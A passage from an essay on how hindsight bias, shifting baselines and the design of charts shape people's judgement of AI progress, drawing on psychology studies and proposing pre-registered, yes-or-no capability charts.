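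Errors of memory matter more, and written records are the simplest way to catch them. Fischhoff and Beyth could detect their students' mistakes only because they had kept the original forecasts. A useful record contains a date, a probability and a description of the result that would settle the question. Very few people write down what they expect from AI, so most of us can't tell how surprised we should be by its progress.

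People can also reduce hindsight bias by thinking about how things might have turned out differently. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues tested this on 194 neuropsychologists, who read a case history and estimated the chances of three diagnoses. Some already knew the correct diagnosis and had to estimate the chances they would have given without knowing it. Hindsight bias was weaker among those who first wrote down a reason for each diagnosis. By analogy, someone who thinks an AI breakthrough was inevitable could list reasons they would have given a year earlier for expecting it to fail.

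The obvious remedy for shifting baselines is to keep examples of what older systems did. Comparing a 2022 model's answer with a 2026 model's answer to the same question should be more informative than trying to remember the older one. Companies withdraw old models, so someone has to save their answers before then. Nobody seems to have tested whether such comparisons change people's judgement of AI progress, but the experiment would be cheap.

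How a trend is presented also affects whether people notice it. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of experiments with 799 participants. Some saw a chart of a town's gradually rising temperatures, while others saw a chart of whether the town's lake froze each year. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, a post about the research, the two sets of data had matching correlations, so the trend was equally strong in both.

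People who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more, and even that the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures. The same thing happened with real data. Further experiments suggested that the yes-or-no charts work by giving people the impression of a sudden shift.

A similar chart for AI could show whether each year's best public model was able to do specific tasks, such as planning a holiday within a budget or finishing a day's programming without help. Most people would probably understand this more easily than a rise from 164 to 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That would need to be tested first, because AI's abilities differ from the weather and most people have no image of them as familiar as a frozen lake.

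The same feature could make such a chart misleading. Liu and colleagues showed that yes-or-no data make a change seem larger, which helps only if people would otherwise underestimate it. Whoever makes the chart also chooses the tasks and the pass marks. A company that wanted to advertise a breakthrough could pick ten tasks its newest model had only just learned, and ten gradual improvements would look like one sudden leap. The safest approach is to choose the tasks before the model comes out and to print the underlying score next to each yes or no.
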